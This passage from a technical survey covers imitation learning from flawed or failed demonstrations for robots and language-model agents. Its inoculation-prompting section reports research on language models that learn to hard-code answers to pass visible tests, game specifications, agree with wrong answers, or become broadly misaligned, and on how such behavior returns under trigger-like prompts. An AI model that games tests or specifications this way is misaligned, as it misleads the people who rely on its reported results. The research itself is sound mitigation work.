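AgentHER keeps some information about the broken condition, because each DPO pair marks the run as a worse match for the original request. But the pair doesn't identify which condition the agent broke or show how to satisfy it. WebArena counts a run as a failure if it breaks a condition in the request, so the higher success rates suggest that the trained agents did not generally start ignoring stated limits. Ding did not measure how the agents treated limits that the request left out.

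The relabeler could loosen a numerical limit instead of deleting it. Under HSL's instructions for WebShop, the relabeler records the price of the chosen product, and a new request could use that price as its cap. A condition like "keep it away from the laptop" has no obvious looser version, which is one reason to enforce such limits separately from the label.

### Asking for the flaw

Another option is to describe the violation in the instruction, as in "carry the cup over the laptop to the upper shelf". The run is then an example of following a request for that route, and no longer an example of what to do when the instruction doesn't mention the laptop.

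This is the idea behind *inoculation prompting*, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed at about the same time in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The trainer adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, leaves the responses unchanged and fine-tunes as usual. At test time, the model gets prompts without the request.

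Tan and colleagues suggest that requesting the flawed behavior works by making it less surprising to the model. If the model is already likely to give a flawed response when asked for one, that response adds little to the loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its general behavior. Without the request, the loss is much higher, and the easiest way to lower it may be to make the model more likely to give flawed responses in general.

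In their simplest test, they trained a model on math answers that were all in capitalized Spanish. When the training prompts included "You always respond in Spanish", the model later answered in capitalized English 35% of the time under one neutral prompt and 75% under another. A model trained the ordinary way did so at most 2% of the time.

Tan and colleagues also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated those answers for three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code, possibly because the prompt explained the malicious answers but not the insecure code.

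Wichers and colleagues trained a model entirely on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test, two of the four wordings led the model to solve more problems correctly than it had before training. The model apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code from these examples without learning to cheat.

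The trainer has to know the flaw in advance, and small changes in wording can matter. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wordings that made the model show the flaw more strongly before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Early experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

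*Recontextualization* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming without modifying the specification*. The model answers one prompt, then trains on that answer as if it had been responding to a different prompt. Tan and colleagues report that this can reduce specification gaming, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

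### When the flaw comes back

Inoculation makes a behavior less common under ordinary prompts, but the model can still produce it. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back harmful answers from models inoculated during training on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues confirmed the problem on three datasets. Harmless prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger the behavior, and so could prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training responses came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

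This is a serious problem for using the technique on constraints. After training on "carry the cup over the laptop", a robot might treat any mention of the laptop as a cue for that route, even in an instruction to avoid the laptop. None of these studies tested robots, but a limit resembles a request to break it, and this kind of resemblance caused trouble in language models.

A prompt's wording only roughly predicts whether it will act as a trigger. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the model's internal activity predicts this better. The prompts that brought back more of the behavior put the model in a state closer to its state during inoculated training. The evidence is a correlation across two behaviors in one family of models.

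Several methods try to narrow the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests stratified inoculation, which produced less of the unwanted behavior than the standard method in all 36 comparisons on prompts that did not ask for it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) names the flaw with an invented word that users are unlikely to type, but prompts that mentioned a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation still raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51.

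*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) had more success with a label that the model learns during training. In one model, none of 1,040 typed prompts reproduced the internal state that the label caused. The label also reduced hard-coding in two of three models, but a typed description of hard-coding still brought it back in one of those two. The method failed on Wichers and colleagues' tasks for toxicity and for agreement with wrong answers.

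## Weighting demonstrations by estimated quality

Relabeling keeps an imperfect demonstration by giving it a different goal. Weighting keeps the original goal and changes how much the demonstration counts. Each demonstrated step gets a *confidence weight* w, and the behavior cloning loss becomes

L(θ) = − Σ w(s, a) log π_θ(a | s, g).

Suppose that at one point in the task, three demonstrations lower the cup and one lifts it toward the upper shelf. Without weights, a policy that fits the data perfectly will lift the cup 25% of the time. If each demonstration that lowers the cup gets a weight of 0.1 and the one that lifts it gets 0.9, the policy will lift the cup 75% of the time (0.9 out of 1.2).

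Weights multiply the number of demonstrations, so enough bad demonstrations can still outweigh the good ones. With 27 demonstrations that lower the cup, each weighted 0.1, lifting is back to 25%. Only a weight of zero removes a behavior regardless of how common it is, and a program that uses only zeros and ones is filtering its data. The hard part is finding good weights. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) points out that several imitation methods minimize this same loss and differ only in their weights.

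### Asking people for confidence scores

The most direct source of quality estimates is a person who watches the recordings. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) uses scores between 0 and 1 for the probability that a step came from an optimal policy. Basketball fans can often tell good plays from bad ones without being able to make the good ones themselves, so scoring may be easier than collecting better demonstrations.

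By Bayes' rule,

p_opt(s, a) = r(s, a) · p(s, a) / α,

where r is the confidence score, p is how often the step occurs in the recordings, p_opt is how often it would occur under an optimal policy, and α is the share of the recordings that came from one. Weighting every step by r/α therefore makes a mixed set of recordings resemble an optimal set. If α is one third, a step with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7, and a step with a score of 0.1 gets 0.3.

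Wu and colleagues assume that people score only a fraction of the steps. Their first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), fills in the rest:

1. Average the available scores to estimate α.
2. Train a classifier on the scored and unscored steps together, and use it to predict the missing scores.
3. Let the learner practice with rewards from a discriminator, as in goalGAIL, but weight each demonstrated step by r/α when training the discriminator.

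Without the weights, step 3 is *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), the method that goalGAIL adapts to multiple goals.

Classifier errors in step 2 carry over into step 3. The second method, IC-GAIL, avoids this by leaving out the classifier. It treats the recordings as a mixture of optimal and non-optimal steps, p = α p_opt + (1 − α) p_non, and builds a second mixture with the learner's steps in place of the optimal ones. The learner trains until the discriminator can't distinguish the two mixtures. Since the non-optimal part is the same in both, they can match only if the learner behaves optimally. There is no separate set of non-optimal steps, so the program approximates one by weighting the scored steps by 1 − r.

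If α, the learner's share of the second mixture, is small, the learner gets hardly any guidance from the discriminator. Wu and colleagues therefore set α to 0.7 in their experiments, although only about a third of the recordings were optimal. IC-GAIL still learned more slowly than 2IWIL, but it reached near-optimal behavior on four of five tasks.

The tasks used simulated robots that walk, hop or swim. An optimal policy and two partly trained ones each supplied a third of the steps. Scores were available for 20% of the steps, so the number of scored steps ranged from 4 to 500 across tasks. Both methods did much better than GAIL trained on all the steps without weights. They also beat a weighted version of GAIL trained only on the scored steps, so the unscored steps were useful too.

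A classifier trained on the demonstrations, not people, produced the scores, and the methods still performed well when Wu and colleagues added random noise to the scores on one task. Human errors may be harder to handle because they need not be random. A person who always marks down slow, careful movements will lower every weight for such movements.

### Learning weights from their effect

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) presents CAIL, a method that needs only a ranking of a few demonstrations from best to worst, not numerical scores. CAIL adjusts the demonstrations' weights until the trained model is consistent with that ranking.

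CAIL has two losses. The inner loss, L_in, measures how well the model imitates the weighted demonstrations, and the outer loss, L_out, measures how good the resulting model is. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Take a trial step on the inner loss with the current weights, which changes the model's parameters from θ to θ′.
2. Calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the outer loss at θ′, and adjust the weights to lower it.
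3. Go back to θ and take a real step on the inner loss with the new weights.

If the inner loss is a weighted sum of the losses ℓ_i for individual steps, the second step amounts to

w_i ← w_i + c ∇L_out(θ′) · ∇ℓ_i(θ),

where c is a small positive number and ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The product is positive when imitating step i would also lower the outer loss. A demonstrated step therefore gains weight if learning from it makes the model better by the outer measure, and loses weight if it makes the model worse.

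In the experiments, the model learned a reward function along with its policy, and the outer loss penalized every pair of ranked demonstrations that this reward function put in the wrong order. The weights thus depended on whether the learned reward agreed with the ranking, and they were updated without testing whether the policy could do the task.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss never rises from one round to the next if it is smooth, the learning rate is small enough, and the gradients of the inner and outer losses point in sufficiently similar directions. With some further assumptions, the smallest expected squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights, over T rounds, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. But a gradient of zero guarantees the best weights only if the outer loss is convex, which rules out false low points. There is little reason to expect a neural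 network's outer loss to be convex.

They tested CAIL on 200 demonstrations per task, with 10 of them ranked. The demonstrations ranged from near-optimal to failed. This table gives the average total reward, where higher is better:

| Task | No weights | 2IWIL | CAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | −25.9 | −23.1 | −7.8 |
| Walking on four legs | 3,016 | 3,474 | 3,826 |
| Moving a bottle, simulated arm | −237.0 | −120.6 | −62.9 |
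| Moving a bottle, real arm | −597.8 | −52.4 | −34.3 |

CAIL's leads over 2IWIL in walking and with the simulated arm were not statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantaged 2IWIL, which needs actual scores but was given evenly spaced numbers based on the ranking. With CAIL, the real arm put the bottle on its platform without hitting the obstacle in all 100 trials. On the reaching task, CAIL scored −8.0 with only two of the 200 demonstrations ranked, about as good as with all of them ranked.

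### Demonstrations from a different body

A perfect demonstration may be useless to a robot that can't carry it out. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) weight each demonstration by the product of its feasibility and optimality scores.

To measure feasibility, they train a model on the learner's random movements to predict which action leads from one state to the next. The learner starts where the demonstration starts and uses this model to follow the demonstration as closely as it can. Feasibility is 1 if the average distance between the two paths is below a lower limit, 0 if above an upper limit, and falls linearly from 1 to 0 between them.

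The optimality score is exp(−(R − R_best)² / 2σ²), where R is the demonstration's total reward and R_best is the highest total reward of any feasible demonstration that started nearby. A demonstration that falls short by σ scores 0.61, and one that falls short by 3σ scores 0.01. The comparison is limited to nearby starts because a car that begins next to its destination will earn more reward than one that begins across town, however well each is driven. The comparison can go wrong if a wall separates two nearby starting points.

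In the hardest tests, only 10 of the 1,000 demonstrations were both optimal and from the learner's own body. The rest were split evenly between poor demonstrations from that body and optimal ones from a different body. The combined score beat 2IWIL, IC-GAIL and a method designed for differing bodies, both in simulation and on a real arm with only three joints free to move. It also beat either score alone on the tasks where the two could be separated.

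Another robot can also supply the confidence scores themselves. Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, start with scored demonstrations from a source robot and unscored ones from a target robot:

1. Train an encoder to turn the source robot's steps into a compact code, and a decoder to predict the confidence score from that code.
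2. Train a second encoder for the target robot until discriminators can't tell its codes, or the scores predicted from them, from the source robot's.
3. Use the second encoder with the original decoder to score the target robot's demonstrations.

The discriminators compare short sequences as well as single steps because the order of events helps with matching. If two robots are making burgers, placing the bottom bun looks much like placing the top one, but only the bottom bun comes before the filling.

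In simulation, scores from a seven-joint arm helped a five-joint arm reach the center of a plate. When the bad demonstrations were only too slow, weighting by these scores raised success from 42.8% to 92.8%, compared with 100% for the true scores. In a harder version with collisions and misplaced landings, success rose from 21.2% to 52.4%. The true scores gave only 59.6% in that version, so most of the remaining failures had some cause other than bad weights. Scores from a simulated arm also helped a real arm put a cube on an upper shelf. The method assumes that every state and action of one robot has a counterpart for the other, which is plausible for a robot and its own simulation but less so for a person and a robot.

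### Comparing with a trusted set

A learner may have a few expert demonstrations and many of mixed quality. Discriminator-weighted behavioral cloning (DWBC), developed by Xu and colleagues, needs no scores, rankings or practice. It trains a discriminator on the two sets and gives more weight to steps in the mixed set that look like expert ones.

An ordinary discriminator would learn to output d = 1 for everything in the trusted set and d = 0 for everything in the mixed set, including its good steps. DWBC's discriminator therefore minimizes a corrected loss:

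L_d = ρ E_trusted[−log d] + E_mixed[−log(1 − d)] − ρ E_trusted[−log(1 − d)].

E is an average over the set, and ρ is the estimated share of expert steps in the mixed set. The second term pushes d toward 0 for every mixed step, and the third cancels that push for steps that also appear in the trusted set. At the minimum, d equals the fraction of a step's occurrences in the mixed set that came from experts. This is the same quantity as Wu and colleagues' confidence score, but obtaining it doesn't require a labeler.

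DWBC also gives the discriminator the policy's probability for each action. If the trusted recordings show only the end of a task, a partly trained policy may help identify good early steps. Each step from the mixed-quality recordings gets the weight 1/(1 − d), where d is the discriminator's output, limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. The weights therefore range from about 1.1 to 10, so the worst steps have less influence but still count.

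Xu and colleagues report that DWBC earned higher total rewards and trained faster than the methods they compared it with. However, *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) argues that the discriminator may no longer estimate the right quantity when it takes the policy's probability as an input. In that paper's experiments, DWBC did well on only one of two types of task, while a method with a simpler classifier did well on both.

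*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) reports that a discriminator becomes biased when the mixed set is far larger than the trusted expert set, and adds a loss term to counter this.

Resemblance to the expert is also a poor measure of quality in states the expert never visited. If every trusted demonstration passes the lamp on the left, a good path on the right will score poorly. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) instead gives weight to actions that improve on the learner's current policy, so the learner can use good actions in states the expert demonstrations don't cover.

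### Using the stated goal as the score

A stated goal can replace the labeler, the ranking or the trusted set. For the first four demonstrations with the cup, a success check gives the one that stops short a weight of 0 and the other three a weight of 1, and a policy that fits those three will always turn toward the upper shelf. If the goal comes with a measure of progress, the scores can be finer than 0 or 1. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) tested 2IWIL and IC-GAIL without human scores, using each demonstrator's rescaled reward as the confidence score. CAIL could use a ranking of the demonstrations by how far from the shelf the cup ended up.

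The check on the final state will also give full weight to the shortcut over the laptop. A second check on the route can fix that if the program multiplies the two results, as Cao and Sadigh do with feasibility and optimality. The four later recordings are a more serious problem. They all end on the lower shelf, so the final-state check gives each of them a weight of 0. If the upper shelf is loose and the stated goal is wrong, this weighting discards the evidence that the goal is wrong.

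A goal can also be used to judge the trained policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) considers demonstrations that all succeed, so a success check can't rank them. It scores the policy's own attempts +1 for success and −1 for failure, and looks for the demonstrations that do most to raise that score. This is a more faithful test than CAIL's outer loss because it depends on what the robot does. The paper also reports that some more intuitive measures of quality selected worse training data than random choice did.

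Smoothness is one such measure. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib and Begum, 2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their motion, because novices tend to make inefficient corrections. Removing the lowest-ranked demonstrations improved policies in simulation and on real robots, on tasks that depend mainly on movement. But a smooth motion to the lower shelf would score well. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) found that scores based only on actions miss structural defects that damage policies. A later audit, *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026), found what its title states.

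### One score for a whole demonstration

Suppose a demonstration has 100 steps. The first 99 grasp a cup well, lift it steadily and move it safely around a laptop, but the last puts it on the wrong shelf. If the whole demonstration gets a weight of 0.1, the 99 good steps count only as much as 9.9 steps with a weight of 1, and the bad step still counts a little. Weighting each step separately could keep all 99 good steps and remove the bad one.

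A single score per demonstration can also give mistakes too much weight. If a demonstrator fumbles a cup and then succeeds, the fumble gets full weight along with everything else. Cao and Sadigh, who score demonstrations this way, argue that important steps still gain influence because they appear in many high-scoring demonstrations. That doesn't help with a useful step that appears only in failed ones.

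Recoveries are often such steps. A robot trained only on clean demonstrations will not learn to rescue a slipping cup, because those demonstrations contain no rescues. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robotics competition, recommends separating progress, mistakes and recoveries within each recording. Until a program can do that reliably, dropping the whole recording may be better. One team found that mistakes could take up much of a bad recording, with only a few recoveries among them.

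Recent methods try to automate the separation. *SARM* (2025) uses a model that estimates from camera images how far along a task is, and weights each action by the progress that follows it. Earlier methods of this type usually needed complete measurements of the robot's surroundings. *WARP-RM* (2026) trains its progress model by replaying successful demonstrations at uneven speeds and sometimes backward, which provides examples of lost progress without recorded failures. In 420 trials with a two-armed robot on two tasks, the rate of progress at the end of a short sequence of actions made a better weight than the average rate over the sequence. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) learns from retries, so that the mistake before a second attempt gets less weight.

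Scoring demonstrations in finer detail does not always give better results. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) compared three ways to filter demonstrations on three tasks that involve contact with objects. Choosing a separate quality measure for each phase of a task was never the best method, and it was the worst on two of the tasks. Bedi recommends looking for one measure that detects the defect in question.

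### An error that every demonstrator makes

For weighted behavior cloning, the best-fitting policy in a given state is

π(a | s) = w(s, a) n(s, a) / Σ w(s, a′) n(s, a′),

where n counts how often the demonstrations contain each action and the sum runs over all actions. If nobody lifted the cup, n is zero for lifting, and no weight can change that. Weights are also only relative. If every demonstration gets a weight of 0.1, the policy will be the same as if every one had got 0.9, although the labeler meant to say that they were all bad.

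A policy can still do better than any single demonstration. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the optimal demonstrations from the walking task, CAIL still did better than the other methods, because poor demonstrations can contain good steps. Weighting can combine a good grasp from one demonstration with a good placement from another, but the demonstrations must include both.

Weighting demonstrations by agreement works well if the majority is right, but it can make a shared error worse. Xu and colleagues describe a method that trains a policy by behavior cloning and then uses its probabilities as weights for the next round. In the opening example, where three demonstrations lower the cup and one lifts it, the first policy lowers the cup 75% of the time. The next round gives lowering a total weight of 3 × 0.75 and lifting 1 × 0.25, so the second policy lowers it 90% of the time, and the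 third 96%.

*Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* describes another method that needs no scores or rankings. According to *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022), it relies on good demonstrations being more consistent than bad ones. This assumption is reasonable when people make different mistakes. If everyone except one person makes the same mistake, such as putting the cup on the lower shelf, the error is the most consistent behavior in the data and the one correct demonstration looks like noise. A success check would show that the others had failed, but without that correct demonstration the learner would still have nothing better to imitate.

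## Learning what to avoid from failed attempts

A weight of zero removes a failed demonstration from training, along with any information about what went wrong. That information is hard to use because the label "failed" applies to the whole recording. The demonstration that stops short looks just like a good one until the arm turns toward the lower shelf. Xie, Li and Zhang write in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods often ignored failed demonstrations or filtered them out because they are hard to use alongside successful ones.

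The mistake can also come long before any visible failure. IMEC-NU's *Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time* describes *trap states*, from which success is no longer possible. For example, a robot that has pushed a cup out of reach may keep moving sensibly for another minute, and the recording doesn't mark when success became impossible.

### Reversing the loss

Giving failed actions a negative weight, rather than a weight of zero, makes training lower their probability. The loss for a failed step is then log π(a | s), without the minus sign. This loss has no lower bound. It is −2.3 when the action has a probability of 0.1, −6.9 when the probability is 0.001, and keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) warn in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* that this makes training numerically unstable.

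Ordinary behavior cloning is stable because its updates shrink as the policy improves. In a network that scores a list of possible actions, the loss raises the score of a demonstrated action with a gradient of size 1 − π, where π is the probability the policy gives that action. This gradient shrinks to zero as the action becomes certain. Reversing the loss to discourage a failed action lowers its score with a gradient of the same size, which grows toward 1 as the action becomes rarer. If the policy outputs a movement and trains on squared error, it can always lower the reversed loss by moving further from the recorded movement, until the arm reaches its limits.

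Even a limited loss would still penalize the wrong steps. Of the eight demonstrations with the cup, three end on the upper shelf and five on the lower. If all eight begin with the same good grasp, training reinforces that grasp three times and penalizes it five times, so the robot learns not to pick up the cup.

Hoang and colleagues cap the loss on bad runs while training on good ones. They prove that a policy that avoids all the bad runs and keeps the good ones in their original proportions is optimal, if such a policy exists. Suppose the original policy keeps its average cost within a limit, and the bad runs are those that exceed the limit without earning above-average reward. The new policy will then also stay within the limit and earn at least as much reward.

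Learning from bad runs alone carries no such guarantee about reward, because every policy that avoids them scores equally well, including one that leaves the cup on the table. Even with good runs included, the policies from the cloning version of the method either earned little reward or broke the cost limit in simulation.

A different version worked much better. It trains a classifier to separate steps in bad runs from a mixture of good steps and the learner's own steps, and rewards the learner for steps that don't resemble the bad ones. It achieved the highest reward within the cost limit in all six simulated environments. Because the runs came from earlier policies, the tests provide little evidence about how well it would work with the mistakes that people make.

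### Searching near a failed movement

Sometimes there are no successes to learn from. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, treat a failed attempt as a movement to avoid but also as a clue about where to search, since the person was presumably trying to succeed. Grollman and Billard (2012), in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, describe the method in more detail. At each position of a joint, the program assigns a probability to every velocity x:

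D(x) = 2 N(x; μ, wide) − N(x; μ, narrow).

N is a bell curve, and μ is the typical velocity in the failed attempts. The two curves have the same center. At the strongest setting they cancel there, leaving a ring of likely velocities around it. The robot uses the most likely velocity, so it moves somewhat faster or slower than the person did.

How far the robot strays from the failed attempts depends on how much they differ. The program sets the strength of exploration to 1 − 1/(1 + v), where v measures the variation among the attempts. If v is 0, the strength is 0 and the robot copies the person; if v is 9, the strength is 0.9 and the robot avoids what the person did. The method relies on a guess that the parts of the movement that vary caused the failure, because people are probably sure of the parts they do the same way every time. The robot will therefore copy any mistake that all the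 attempts share.

Grollman and Billard tested this on two tasks that used one joint of a robot arm: knocking a foam block upright from below and launching a ball into a basket with a catapult. Starting from two failed demonstrations with no score for its attempts, the robot succeeded after an average of 4.2 trials with the block and 6.7 with the ball.

The method did not scale well. In simulated searches over up to four numbers, such as the position of a golf ball and the speed and angle of the shot, the best strategy overall was to ignore the method's holes and search around the person's last attempt. On one difficult task, this strategy took an average of 335 trials when it started from one person's failures, compared with 6,547 for a version with holes. For another person, the version with holes was faster, at 59 trials compared with 198.

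Geometry probably explains part of this. An excluded region that spans a fifth of each number's range rules out a fifth of the possibilities when there is one number to choose, but only 0.16% when there are four. With four numbers, the location of the failed attempts is then more informative than the fact that they failed.

In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard (2013) similarly found that a robot learned to play ping pong faster from failed human demonstrations than with a random strategy, especially when there were more parameters to choose. The robot also became more reliable than any of its human teachers.

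### Comparing failures with successes

If the learner has successes as well, it can look for what sets the failures apart. *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* (2016), by Shiarlis and colleagues, does this with features such as how far the cup tilts. It builds on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy with the same average features as the demonstrations. Many policies can have those averages, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, so the method picks the most random one. Shiarlis and colleagues add a term for failures:

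maximize H(π) + Σ (w_k z_k − λ w_k² / 2), where z_k = μ_k(π) − μ_k(failures),

subject to μ_k(π) = μ_k(successes) for every feature k.

H(π) measures how random the policy is, and μ_k is the average amount of feature k along a path. The failures contribute w_k to the reward for feature k, and λ keeps these contributions small. For a given gap z_k, the best choice is w_k = z_k/λ, which adds z_k²/(2λ) to the objective. So a policy scores better the more its features differ from those of the failures.

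Suppose the cup tilts by 5 degrees in successes and 25 degrees in failures. A policy that matches the successes has a tilt gap of −20 from the failures, so the failures contribute −20/λ to the reward for tilting. If the grip is equally firm in both sets, its gap is zero and the failures don't affect the reward for grip. The method can therefore penalize tilt without penalizing grip, provided that tilt is one of the features.

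On simulated and real-robot data, the method learned faster and generalized better than maximum entropy learning from successes alone, especially when successes were few. Shiarlis and colleagues note that failures may also be easier to produce on purpose. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapts the method to a reward computed by a neural network.

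The objective suggests that failures can change the final policy if they start from situations the successes don't cover. If successes and failures start from the same situations and the policy matches the successes exactly, every z_k is already fixed, so the failures can't change the final policy, though they can still speed up the search for it.

*SafeDICE* (2023) compares the two kinds of demonstration without learning a reward. It starts with a set of demonstrations labeled as bad and an unlabeled set that contains both good and bad ones. If a share α of the unlabeled set is bad, subtraction gives the frequency of each step in the good part:

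p_good = (p_unlabeled − α p_bad) / (1 − α).

For example, suppose 40% of the unlabeled demonstrations and 80% of the labeled bad ones carry the cup over the laptop, and α is 0.5. That route's estimated share of the good demonstrations is (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0, so the learner stops imitating it. A grasp that is equally common in both sets keeps its full frequency, whereas the reversed loss gets this case wrong. The result depends on α, and an estimate of 0.25 would leave the route over the laptop with a share of 27%.

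The bad label can mean a missed goal or a broken constraint, but somebody has to supply it. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* that SafeDICE needs recorded actions and cannot improve through practice.

Both methods can do harm if the labels are wrong. If the upper shelf is loose and the four later recordings are labeled as failures, the robot would learn to avoid the only safe shelf.

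### Letting failures change the values but not the actions

A robot can also learn from failures how dangerous a situation is, without learning any actions from them. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, do this for robots that have to reach a target without hitting anything. They use successful and failed runs to train a *value function*, an estimate of how well things will go from a given situation onward. The policy trains only on successful runs, with the loss

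L = − Σ exp(A(s, a)) log π(a | s).

A is the *advantage*, or how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average in that situation. An action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37.

Suppose one successful run goes through the middle of a doorway and another just misses the frame. If other runs hit the frame, the estimated value near it falls, and so does the weight of the second run. The robot learns to prefer the middle without imitating a crash. But the weights are always positive, so risky actions become less likely but are never ruled out. RECAP, a training method for large robot models, also trains the policy on poor actions but labels them as poor.

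Wang and colleagues collected nine steps from successful runs for every step from a run that ended in a collision. When training the value function, they reduced collision data to 1.5% of each batch so that the robot would not become too cautious. The table shows average results in three simulated rooms.

| Training | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning on successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
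| Value-based training on successes | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Value-based training on everything mixed together | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Failures train only the values | 85.3% | 10.9% |

The last method did best in every room, but the gains were modest and the ranges of results overlapped. Mixing in the failures gave worse results than leaving them out, which supports separating the two roles. The method also guided a wheeled robot and a four-legged one to their targets without collisions in real rooms where the other methods crashed or got stuck. As in Hoang and colleagues' tests, the data came from a trained policy, not from people.

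### Finding the step to blame

A value function can also help locate the mistake within a failed attempt. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, present Failure-Aware Retry, which lets a robot learn from a failure before it tries again:

1. The program measures how much the estimated value changed during each short sequence of actions, and blames the sequences with the worst changes.
2. For each situation where it found a mistake, it samples other sequences from the current policy. It drops those that are too similar to the mistake or too different from it, and keeps the ones with the highest estimated value.
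3. It trains the policy to prefer these alternatives to the mistake. This takes ten small updates and a few seconds.
4. The robot returns to its starting pose, leaves the objects where they are, and tries again with small random changes to its movements.

The third step uses the loss −log σ(β[ℓ(bad) − ℓ(good)]), where ℓ is the policy's error in reproducing a sequence, β scales the difference in error, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Once the error on the bad sequence is well above the error on the good one, the loss is nearly flat and has little further effect on the policy. The reversed cloning loss does not level off in this way.

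In one test, the robot pushed a can away while trying to grasp it. The program traced the failure to the moment of contact, and the robot picked up the can on its second attempt.

Hao and colleagues report an average gain of 17.6 percentage points in simulation, but this compares up to five attempts with a single one. A robot that retried without learning anything also did much better than one with a single attempt. Compared with that robot, Failure-Aware Retry raised average success from 59.1% to 63.4% on one group of tasks and from 64.9% to 70.9% on another.

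They also removed parts of the method in six test settings. The full version succeeded 74.9% of the time, and blaming the whole attempt instead of selected steps gave 72.0%, a small difference given the variation between runs. Training only against the mistakes, with no better alternatives to prefer, gave 61.3%, worse than the 68.3% from trying again with no training. Training only on the alternatives gave 72.9%, so most of the benefit came from showing the robot something better to do.

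### Failed runs of language-model agents

*Trial and Error* (2024) applies the same principle to language-model agents through exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). The agent first learns from successful expert runs by behavior cloning, then attempts the training tasks. The program pairs each failed attempt with an expert's success on the same task, and direct preference optimization trains the agent to prefer the success. The attempts, pairing and preference training then repeat.

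The loss depends on the difference between two sums of log-probabilities, one for each run. If both runs begin with the same six steps, those steps cancel out, so the agent isn't penalized for a good start. After the runs diverge, the loss lowers the probability of every later step in the failed run, including the sensible ones.

Pairing failures with demonstrations seems to help. The DPO baseline in Li and colleagues' experiments was trained on such pairs and beat fine-tuning alone on all three benchmarks.

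ETO can't form a pair for a task that the expert also failed. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) addresses those tasks. Expert agents succeed mostly on easy tasks, so their successes include few hard ones. But their failed runs often contain a good plan and some of the key steps. For example, an expert shopping for shoes might find the right product and then choose the wrong size.

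The method replays part of the expert's failed run, then lets the agent in training take over. If the agent then succeeds, the program can keep the opening and train on it. Unlike relabeling, this doesn't change the original goal. The agent's success shows that the task was still solvable after the opening, but not that every step in the opening helped.

The agent trained with the help of the expert's failures completed 62% of shopping tasks on WebShop, compared with 53.6% for an agent trained only on successful runs and 35.6% for GPT-4, the expert. An expert's failures can therefore help train an agent that does much better than the expert.

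### Mistakes that the demonstrator corrects

Some flawed demonstrations are worth imitating as they are. In *From Virtual Demonstration to Real-World Manipulation Using LSTM and MDN*, Rahmatizadeh, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2018) asked one person to control a simulated gripper with a mouse and keyboard. The person missed grasps, dropped the box and pushed it too far, but usually tried to correct these mistakes. The researchers trained on every demonstration, including those that never reached the goal.

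The resulting policy could correct its own mistakes. When a real robot tried to turn a box by pushing its corner and missed, it tried again closer to the middle. It put a box on a shelf in 80% of trials and pushed one into position in 60%, although the real gripper, box and friction all differed from the simulation. Rahmatizadeh and colleagues argue that it would rarely have finished without correcting itself. That is plausible, but they did not train a second policy without the flawed demonstrations, so it is unknown how much those demonstrations helped.

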